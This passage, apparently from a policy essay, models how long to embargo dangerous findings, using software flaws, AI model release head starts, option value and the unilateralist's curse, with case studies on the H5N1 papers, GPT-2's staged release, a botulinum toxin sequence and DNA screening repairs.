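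A patch reduces both *h* and *d*. Suppose λ is 0.05 and 90% of users have installed a patch by month 2, so that *h* is 2 and *d* is 3. Another month of silence is then worth only half a unit, compared with about 14 units without the patch, and it is worth nothing once *S* drops below 0.8.

The patch may push *S* below that level. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal analysed this problem for software companies in *Network Security Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy*. An update protects only the customers who install it, while disclosing it helps attackers work out the flaw. If attackers can do this almost at once, as Silvanovich assumes, *S* falls to zero on the day of the patch and, under the formula, it is better to publish immediately. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, found that the time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably. Attackers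 may therefore not be using most patches as quickly as they could, and a short wait after a patch may still protect some people.

The model also rests on the assumption that attacks begin as soon as the researcher publishes. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a scenario in which attackers need three months to build a weapon from a published flaw and the vendor needs six months to patch it, so immediate publication exposes users for three months. If the attackers needed only a day, users would be exposed for almost all six months. Early publication is therefore more harmful when weapons can be built faster, but so is silence when flaws can be rediscovered faster. AI seems to be speeding up both weapon-building and rediscovery, so it doesn't necessarily justify shorter embargoes.

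### A risk that keeps rising

Suppose a laboratory has a finding that could help someone make a weapon. Nobody else has it or will find it, so *S* is 1. Publication would bring 3 units of benefit a month and, at first, 1 unit of harm. The harm doubles every year as equipment gets cheaper. No defence exists, so a warning would not prevent any harm and *d* is zero.

| Publish after | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Value of the embargo |
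|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 | 36 | −19 |
| 19 months | 35 | 57 | −22 |
| 24 months | 52 | 72 | −20 |
| 33 months | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 48 months | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| 60 months | 537 | 180 | 357 |

Publishing in month 19 is the worst choice because the laboratory takes all the losses from secrecy and gets none of the gains. Until then, the monthly benefit of publication is greater than the harm, so each month of secrecy loses value. From month 19 on, each month of secrecy gains value, but the laboratory doesn't recover its earlier losses until month 33.

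The laboratory should therefore either publish the finding at once or withhold it for a long time. A two-year embargo would be worse than either publishing now or keeping the finding secret for good, though a committee split evenly between those two positions might see it as a fair compromise. A committee that has already waited 19 months should keep waiting, because it can't get the lost benefits back and secrecy is about to become worthwhile.

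This also means that the laboratory has to add up the effects of waiting over the whole period, rather than ask each month whether one more month would help. Asking monthly works for the recipe and the software flaw, because the gain from waiting only falls. Here the answer in the first month would be no, so the laboratory would publish and miss a five-year embargo worth 357 units.

The early losses occur only because publication does more good than harm at first. If the harm started at 4 units a month instead of 1, secrecy would be worthwhile from the first day. Many weapons findings are probably like this. The middle period is more likely for a result that is useful to many scientists but hardly anyone could misuse yet.

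A defence that is sure to arrive soon is a reason to publish this finding immediately. If a complete defence will be ready in month 24 whatever the laboratory does, publishing now brings 72 units of benefit and can do only 52 units of harm before then. If the defence will not be ready until month 48, the laboratory should wait until then to publish.

Even a small chance of leakage greatly changes the answer. With a 3% chance each month that an attacker gets the finding anyway, the worst date for publication moves from month 19 to about month 40, and the embargo doesn't break even until month 69. At about 6% a month, *S* falls as fast as *h* grows, so the embargo never breaks even and the laboratory should publish at once. If it wrongly believed that nobody else would find the result and kept quiet for five years, it would lose 124 units instead of gaining 357. A laboratory considering a very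 long embargo therefore needs better evidence about rediscovery than one considering a wait of a few months, but is less likely to have it.

### Deadlines that hurry the vendor

A vendor that doesn't bear all its customers' losses may delay a repair until it faces a deadline, so the length of the embargo can affect the date of the fix. The calculation so far has left this out. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the problem with a public body that decides how long to protect the vendor from disclosure and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a best deadline between immediate disclosure and indefinite secrecy. The deadline has to give the vendor enough time to write a patch but not enough to put the work off.

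The software flaw from earlier shows how much this can matter. The calculation keeps λ at 0.05, ignores *b*, and assumes that a patch protects everyone as soon as it comes out. If the vendor has no deadline and takes nine months, attackers who find the flaw before the patch will do about 88 units of harm on average. If a three-month deadline makes the vendor finish in three months, the average harm drops to 11. But if the vendor misses the deadline and still takes nine months, publication exposes users for the remaining six months and the average harm rises to 131.

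The deadline is therefore worth setting if it has more than about a 36% chance of working. When the embargo did not affect the date of the fix, the same flaw justified waiting 9.6 months. Hurrying the vendor is a separate reason for a short embargo, even when rediscovery is slow.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines work. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of programmes that pay people to report flaws, cites earlier research by Arora and others that found disclosure speeds up patching. *SoK* examined 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. Among vendors that produced a fix, the median time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to use most of the time they get, though nobody can tell from a single deadline how long they would have taken without it. In the latest six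 weeks, which cover only 28 fixes, the median rose to 148 days.

Some vendors can work faster. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed reports from outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and reports credited to an AI system in 16 to 26. But outside maintainers who were sent reports in bulk fixed only 5% to 26% of them, and that share was no higher before language models. If the maintainers in the example were just as unlikely to meet a deadline, publishing on schedule would do more harm than good. Some of the unfixed reports may have been minor or wrong, though, and a carefully checked report would have a better chance of being fixed.

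Deadlines also affect the quality of the repair. A vendor in a hurry may release a patch that breaks other software, and affected customers may put off installing the next one. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* notes that economists have extended the basic model to include patch quality, partial adoption and workarounds, which let users protect themselves temporarily. A good workaround reduces the harm of publishing before a patch is ready. In biology, few findings that enable misuse have a workaround, or a vendor that would work faster under a deadline.

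According to *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, disclosure mostly gives attackers flaws they would not have found. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and argue that AI is reducing the effort of searching towards zero. Their argument favours disclosure only for findings that a computer can easily search for.

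### Choosing a head start for defenders

Developers face a similar timing problem when they give a dangerous AI model to defenders before the public. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculated the chance that defenders finish their work in time. If they finish at rate μ, attackers get a comparable model elsewhere at rate λ, and the developer releases the model after time τ, the chance is

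μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ adds up all the ways attackers might get such a model, including theft, distillation and a foreign competitor's release. Commey gives an example in which defenders need an average of two years and attackers an average of three months. A one-year head start gives the defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and a century gives them almost the same chance. To improve their chances further, the defenders would have to work faster. If delay has any downside, the best head start shrinks towards zero as λ rises.

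Landolt and colleagues calculated a specific waiting time by modelling a race in which defenders detect flaws, then write, test and ship patches, while attackers look for flaws or work them out from the patches. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release to everyone, it cut the frequency of attacks in the model from 0.34 to 0.27. Faster patch writing and testing had the biggest effect on the outcome.

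The 168 days should not be taken as a target. Landolt and colleagues estimated each AI model's abilities by asking five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1. They also chose a penalty for delay from the range where the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum, so a moderate answer was partly built in. The best head start was 84 days when the race had one flaw instead of two. The game also assumes that attackers have only the previous generation of AI until the developer releases the new one. In reality, the weights of GLM-5.3 came out before the 168 days were over, so attackers could have had a similar model by then.

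Commey's main example, which caps the head start at two years, gives a best head start of 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation. In some cases where attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders do, the best head start is either a few days or nearly two years. The choice between them matters little, because both beat immediate release by less than 0.01 on a scale where the typical gap between the best policy and the next best is 0.227. A developer in that position could reasonably choose whichever is easier to run.

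### Where the numbers come from

Multiplying *h*, *d* and *b* by the same amount leaves the length of an embargo unchanged, so people don't have to agree on what a unit of harm is worth in dollars or lives. But the length does depend on how much the benefits of open science are worth compared with a small chance of a massacre, and many people won't agree on that. For the rising risk, doubling *b* from 3 to 6 moves the break-even point from 33 months to a little over 50, while cutting *b* to 1 makes secrecy worthwhile from the beginning. Two people who accept the same forecast of what attackers will do could therefore disagree about whether to publish immediately or never.

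The forecasts are also guesses, because a laboratory rarely knows who else has its finding. Commey tested how much such guesses matter by trying 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping an AI model under the developer's control permanently was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when each assumption had a narrow range, and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide. The difference shows how easily an analyst can affect the result by deciding which numbers are plausible, though neither percentage is the probability that the policy is right. The simple embargo formula has the same weakness, and it also ignores anything the laboratory might learn while it waits.

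The most serious problem with long embargoes is that they may delay work on a defence. Suppose nobody starts building a defence against the rising risk until the finding is public, and the work then takes two years. If the laboratory publishes at once, the finding does 52 units of harm before the defence is ready. If it publishes after five years, the finding does about 1,660, because each month of exposure is by then 32 times as harmful. The five-year embargo looked best in the table only because the calculation left out the possibility that publishing earlier would bring the defence forward. Unless the laboratory is willing to keep the finding secret permanently, it should publish immediately or find people who will start building the defence after a private warning.

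## The value of waiting when publication cannot be undone

A laboratory can't take back a published finding, but if it waits, it can usually still publish next month. The embargo formula doesn't account for this difference because it leaves out anything the laboratory might learn during the delay. If new information could change the decision, waiting has an extra value, which economists call *option value*.

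### Forests, factories and findings

The idea comes from disputes about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land now or wait, when development is permanent and the value of the untouched land will become clearer later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

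Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed a similar theory for business investment. A firm can build a factory today, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Waiting is like holding a call option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share later at a set price without having to. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, option value is

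E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A is the value of going ahead, B is the value of holding back, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose today. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns more can always ignore what they learned.

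Waiting also has drawbacks. Ben Bernanke's rule is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting (Bernanke, 1980, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*).

### A finding that is probably safe

Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it would do 10 units of good if it is safe and 40 units of harm if it is dangerous, so publishing now has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. If the laboratory waits until it knows the truth, it will publish only if the finding is safe. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 9 minus the loss from the delay, so the laboratory should wait if that loss is less than 4.

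Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the finding leaks before the laboratory learns the truth, and that a leak does the same good and harm as publication. Waiting is then worth 9 if the finding stays secret and 5 if it leaks, or 7 on average, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The laboratory should wait only if that loss is less than 2.

The value of waiting also depends on how suspicious the finding looks at the start.

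| Chance that the finding is dangerous | Publish now | Wait for the truth | Gain over the best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | −15 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | −35 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting is worth most at 20%, where publishing and withholding look equally good. In the last two rows, a laboratory that had to decide today would withhold the finding permanently and get nothing. Waiting helps there because the finding may turn out to be safe. Option value is therefore an argument against withholding a finding permanently as well as against rushing to publish it.

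### When waiting is worth less

Fisher stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A laboratory that withholds a finding for six months without asking anyone about it accepts the drawbacks of delay and will probably learn little.

Even a real inquiry may be too weak to affect the decision to publish. In the first example, a review that caught 60% of dangerous findings and raised no false alarms would be worth 2.4 instead of 4. A review that caught only 20% and wrongly flagged 10% of safe findings would be worth nothing. Most of the findings it flagged would be safe, and publishing them would still do slightly more good than harm on average, so the laboratory should publish regardless of what the reviewers decided.

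The original theory also depends on information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". Some facts relevant to a finding arrive this way, such as next year's equipment prices. Others may emerge only after publication, when outsiders try to repeat the experiment and discover that it doesn't work. A laboratory can't learn those by keeping quiet, though it might learn some by showing the work to a few people in confidence.

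The effects of delay can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. If a finding would help doctors treat a disease, publishing it after an embargo cannot save the patients who died in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an epidemic starts during the delay, and that publishing beforehand would have prevented 100 units of harm. The delay then causes 5 units of harm on average, which is more than the 4 units it is worth in the example.

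Other people may also publish first. If the rediscovery rate is 10% a month and a laboratory needs six months to learn the truth, there is a 55% chance that the finding will still be secret by then. If anyone who rediscovers the finding publishes it, this risk reduces the gain from waiting from 4 to 2.2.

Finally, a laboratory that delays publication may never publish. The people who understood the finding may leave, and nobody gets into trouble for failing to reopen an old file. If there is more than a 44% chance that the laboratory will never publish a safe finding, waiting is worse than publishing today, even if the delay does no other harm. A review date can force someone to decide whether to publish.

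### One secret, several holders

When several people hold the same unpublished finding, any one of them can end the wait for all the others by publishing it. If each acts on their own judgement, the person most optimistic about publishing decides, and a harmful finding is too likely to come out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

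In their model, everyone wants the best for the world but estimates the value of publication with some random error. If each holder has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that publication would do good, the chance that at least one of *N* holders publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of publication is −1 and holders' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder would wrongly publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder wrongly publishes is 29% with two holders, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. The risk rises as holders are added, even though all of them are careful and none is selfish or biased.

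The holders can share their evidence and reasoning, but people often still disagree afterwards, and sharing the details may itself be dangerous. They can also vote. In the same example, a majority of five holders would wrongly favour publication about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of them would publish alone.

A holder who can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a case in which the true values also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each holder should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above 1 when there are four. The threshold rises because a holder's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, and their reluctance suggests that the holder is too optimistic.

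That reasoning works only if the others stayed silent because they thought publication would do harm. If four AI companies withhold a training insight to protect their profits, their silence is weak evidence that a fifth would harm the public by publishing it. Their silence about a way to make a toxin would be much stronger evidence of harm.

The curse also works in reverse if publication needs the consent of all five holders, because the most pessimistic one decides. A beneficial finding with a true value of 1 would stay secret 58% of the time. A laboratory that gives each of its lawyers, security staff and executives a veto should expect to withhold too much.

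The main objection to the principle of conformity is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues, who defend the principle, admit history doesn't clearly support it. They answer the objection by noting that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In AI today, commercial secrecy could play the part that deference did, at least for training insights, because companies already have a strong reason to keep quiet.

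### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) pointed out that this figure leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor, so it probably overstates the danger.

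Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member of the board.

On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) explained that the recommendation was not binding and the government was trying to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need for the details. The journals agreed to consider leaving out the details if such a system existed, and *Science* wanted a written plan for it.

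Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference in Malta that September, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The central idea was therefore public by the time the board tried to protect the methods.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 experts in Geneva, including both lead researchers. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they unanimously agreed nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing redacted papers. Most wanted the journals to wait and then publish everything. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, disagreed about full publication. The group thought delaying the complete papers would do more for public health than rushing out part of them, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of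 flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). Partial publication would also have been irreversible, and it would have alerted the world to the danger while withholding the details from many people who could prepare for it.

### What changed between the votes

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

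One reason was new information about how deadly the virus was. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says one of the study's authors clarified that the altered virus spread between ferrets through the air but killed them only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to make the virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

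The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion about Fouchier's virus. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they thought it looked as dangerous as the natural strain, which was known to be highly dangerous to humans. The author's clarification does not settle this, because the natural virus also killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The three-month delay had produced a relevant fact, but the board still disagreed about what it meant for humans.

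The board also heard unpublished evidence about how the virus was changing in the wild, which made the mutation data look more useful for spotting dangerous strains. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that his team was able to explain how few mutations the circulating viruses would need. Security officials gave a classified briefing. Members worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information, which could damage cooperation on flu.

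Another reason was that after more than three months, the government still had no system for giving the details only to people who needed them. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on". The board had chosen this middle course in December and later learned that it wasn't available. That was useful to know, but the government might have found out before the first vote by asking its agencies.

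In deciding whether to restrict a paper, the board mainly asked whether someone could directly misuse it to cause serious harm in the near term. That would be a sensible test for a short delay, which the board could review, but it is less suitable for publication, which cannot be undone if the risk later rises. In its November report, the board partly recognised this by advising reviewers to consider how quickly technology spreads.

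NIH's director accepted the recommendations in April (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work and had invoked European export-control law, so even a unanimous American board could not have settled the matter alone. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. Both had been due in mid-March, so the dispute delayed Kawaoka's paper by only about seven weeks.

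### What the critics made of the delay

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, thought officials had designed the March meeting to change the board's mind. In a leaked letter, described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. He complained that the experts who explained how hard it would be to repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, and that nobody from front-line surveillance had spoken. If he was right, the second review was like the weak one in the earlier example, which may not be worth waiting for. NIH rejected the charge. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, replied that many members had found the briefing thorough and helpful, and that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance (CIDRAP News'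 *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

*Gain-of-Function Research* collects the arguments of other critics, who doubted that publication would bring the promised benefits. They argued that a natural pandemic strain might have different mutations from the laboratory ones, and that surveillance might be too weak to catch it in time. If they were right, the paper would barely have helped surveillance, so publishing it seven weeks late did little harm, but there was also less reason to publish it at all.

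The WHO group had wanted time to explain the research to the public and to review its safety. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman feared "explaining" would mean talking people out of their worries. He also thought the argument over publication had distracted everyone from what the papers suggested about a natural pandemic.

The controversy did lead to new rules. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing risky research when scientists apply for federal money, and in 2013 it added stricter conditions for H5N1 experiments like these. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces later American policy on such viruses back to the 2013 conditions. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for a year. However, the 2012 policy revived advice the board had given in 2007, so officials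 already had the idea and needed a reason to act on it. The public alarm may have led to both the rules and the pause even if the papers had come out on time.

Ehrlich thought the review had come far too late, since the funders could have recognised the danger when they first read the proposals. Stopping or changing an experiment at that stage leaves no manuscript to leak. Osterholm revealed in his letter that by March 2012 Fouchier had told the board about another mutation, absent from the paper under review, that let the virus spread between ferrets without the repeated passing from animal to animal used before. The government still had no way to share such a result with only the people who needed it.

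## Ending an embargo by date, by event or in stages

A laboratory that delays publishing a finding has to decide what will end the delay. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists five ways to time a release. A developer can publish immediately or on a date set in advance (a *fixed-term embargo*). It can reconsider the risk at regular intervals, such as every two months, or wait for an outside event (a *condition-triggered embargo*). Or it can release increasingly powerful versions, on a schedule or as events allow. This last option is a kind of *staged disclosure*, which also includes releasing a finding in parts or to one group after another.

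| Rule | Who decides | What they have to observe | How it can fail | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | The holder, once | Nothing | Attackers use the finding before anyone has prepared | Little danger, or a secret that won't keep |
| Fixed date | The holder, at the start | The calendar | The date comes before the defence, or long after it | Falling profile |
| Periodic review | A committee, repeatedly | The current risk | Members renew the embargo out of habit, or release the finding by mistake | Flat or rising profile |
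| Outside event | Whoever judges that it has happened | The event | It never happens, nobody can see it, or the judge has a stake in the answer | Profile that ends when a defence arrives |
| Stages | The holder, before each stage | The effects of the last stage | Early stages reveal too little about later ones | Unclear profile, or parts that differ in danger |

### Dates, events and mixtures

When an embargo ends on a set date, it is easy to check whether the developer has met it. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its date for releasing Grok 3. But the date stays the same even if defences aren't ready. A two-week hold like the one on GLM-5.3's weights ends on the same day whether maintainers have fixed ten flaws or a thousand.

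An embargo that ends with an event can track the danger more closely than one that ends on a fixed date. The holder might wait for a defence or, in Ovadya and Whittlestone's example, for someone else to publish the same thing. However, a defence may never arrive, and a rival who finds the same training insight may keep quiet about it. People can also disagree about whether the event has happened, especially if one of them gains from the answer. Project Zero stopped tying its deadlines to the vendor's fix partly to avoid arguments about whether a flaw counted as fixed.

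A holder can withhold a finding until a particular event, such as the completion of a defence, but also set a latest date for release. If researchers have a 5% chance each month of finishing the defence, there is about a 29% chance that they will still not have finished after two years. With a two-year limit, the embargo would end then even without a defence.

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of publishing without a defence |
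|---|---|---|
| Publish after 14 months | 14 months | 50% |
| Publish when the defence is ready | 20 months | 0% |
| Publish when the defence is ready, or after 24 months | 14 months | 30% |

On average, the mixed rule delays science no longer than the fixed date does, but it is much less likely to release the finding while people are unprotected. This is because it ends early when the defence comes early and waits longer only when the defence comes late. If there is a 20% chance that no defence is possible, the pure event rule has a 20% chance of never ending, even though it looks safest.

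The latest date for ending an embargo can also trigger a review instead of automatic publication. The holder must then justify withholding the finding as if the embargo were starting that day. This works better when the risk is rising, because more people could misuse the finding after 24 months than at the start.

Each review is another chance to publish a dangerous finding by mistake. If the chance of that is 5% per review, the chance of at least one mistaken release over five years is 23% with yearly reviews and 79% with reviews every two months. The actual difference is smaller, because the same people looking at the same evidence will usually give the same answer. Still, a committee that expects little to change in two months has no good reason to meet that often. It could meet once a year, and sooner if someone brings new evidence.

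### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 combined stages, a rough schedule and a condition. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI planned to release the full version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version changed that plan. This wording left OpenAI to decide how much misuse would justify a change.

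During the nine months, researchers learned more about how credible people found GPT-2's text. MIT Technology Review reported that readers in a Cornell study believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as those in the New York Times. Cornell researchers also had people rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The final doubling in size added less than a third as much credibility as the one before it. This was some reason to think the last stage would be safe, although a credibility score doesn't measure how cheaply someone could fill a website with fake reviews. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use without human judges.

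It is less clear that the stages produced this knowledge. OpenAI had given the full model to selected research institutions, which could study it without waiting for the public stages. These partners were Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. The public stages mainly added a chance to see how people used the smaller versions.

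OpenAI did not see the large amount of machine-written spam it had feared, but this was weak evidence that the next version would be safe. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that a capability nobody has misused yet may be close to misuse or very far from it. Criminals first have to notice the capability, then turn it into something they can use, then find it worth using. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video as it plays, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Once someone makes such a product, the wider access is hard to reverse, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the *access ratchet*. The absence of misuse so far is therefore a poor trigger for the next stage, unless the developer also knows how close criminals are to misusing the capability.

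Reviewers can also miss a large change when it happens in small steps. Ovadya and Whittlestone's "slow drip problem" is the difficulty of saying when gradually advancing research becomes dangerous. Each new version of GPT-2 was two or three times the size of the one before, and the last was more than twelve times the size of the first. A reviewer who compared only neighbouring versions might never have found a reason to stop. Comparing each new version with the first as well would have helped.

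OpenAI kept to its schedule after the schedule had lost much of its purpose. In August two students published their own full-size version, and other developers released larger models that autumn. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models in November but said it had kept to its plan to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable aim for an experiment, but the extra delay probably hurt or protected hardly anyone. If OpenAI had added "or when somebody else publishes an equivalent model" to its plan, the embargo would have ended more than two months earlier.

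### A toxin that already had an antitoxin

In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to end an embargo on a botulinum toxin's genetic sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps*, but one had apparently existed before the embargo began. A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health had found the unfamiliar toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Doctors had antitoxins for all seven known types, but the team reported that none worked on this one. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, so the team published its papers that October without the sequence, which would have helped someone make the toxin.

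Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, supported the decision and commended the journal and the researchers. They thought an antitoxin would probably be feasible fairly soon. They also asked who would have access to the sequence in the meantime, how it would be preserved for later generations, and whether the embargo had a "sunset" provision that would eventually end it.

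Access to the bacterium mattered most, because other laboratories could not test antitoxins without it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several federal agencies also asked Arnon for it. That September, an exasperated official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon, saying he was ready to "declare defeat". When the German researcher Andreas Rummel asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

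Once the CDC had the bacterium, it and researchers at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin. An existing antitoxin blocked it completely in mice and cultured nerve cells. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. CIDRAP reported that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which the CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed was less potent. If so, the team had made an understandable mistake that other laboratories could have found much sooner.

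The sequence came out before the CDC had published its results. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who knew that early tests of the antitoxin had gone well, sequenced the bacterium again and made the data public in December 2014. *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014) lists Rummel as a co-author. The embargo had lasted 14 months from the first papers, but the CDC could not start checking whether it was necessary until three months in.

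The California team was also badly placed to judge whether the trigger had been met. Scientists generally recognise a new type of botulinum toxin by the failure of existing antitoxins, so a test showing that one worked would undermine the team's claim to have found a new type. Nobody has shown that this influenced Arnon. A federal scientist who had wanted the bacterium, and described himself as Arnon's friend, thought he was acting on conviction. The department said it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. Having a neutral laboratory hold the bacterium and run the test would have removed any doubt about motives. Paul Keim, the former chair of the US biosecurity board, proposed giving such data to a third party without a conflict of interest, or setting a date for its release. He also thought the California team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality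 agreements.

The federal government did not impose the embargo. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) states that the government neither recommended withholding the sequence nor attached conditions to publication. One of the journal's reviewers had advised against publishing without the sequence and suggested waiting a year or two, then publishing everything once countermeasures existed. Ron Fouchier, who worked on the bird flu experiments, also asked why the team couldn't wait. Waiting would have kept the papers complete, but outside experts might have learned of the toxin later and had less chance to challenge the claim about antitoxins.

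Arnon's team might have lost control of the sequence anyway. Arnon warned the journal's editors that anyone could request it under California's public records law, and his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives in case of hackers. In 2021 the team itself published a complete genome, still calling the toxin a new type, in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021).

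### Repairing DNA screening before publication

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began investigating whether someone could use freely available AI tools to get a toxin past DNA companies' screening. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin. They changed much of the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure and the parts that make it work. Existing filters missed the variants, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The researchers worked only on computers, so they did not find out how poisonous the variants would be.

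Horvitz and his colleagues then told the people who could repair the filters. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, makers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They delayed publication until the repairs were "in place and widely adopted", according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, nearly two years after the project began.

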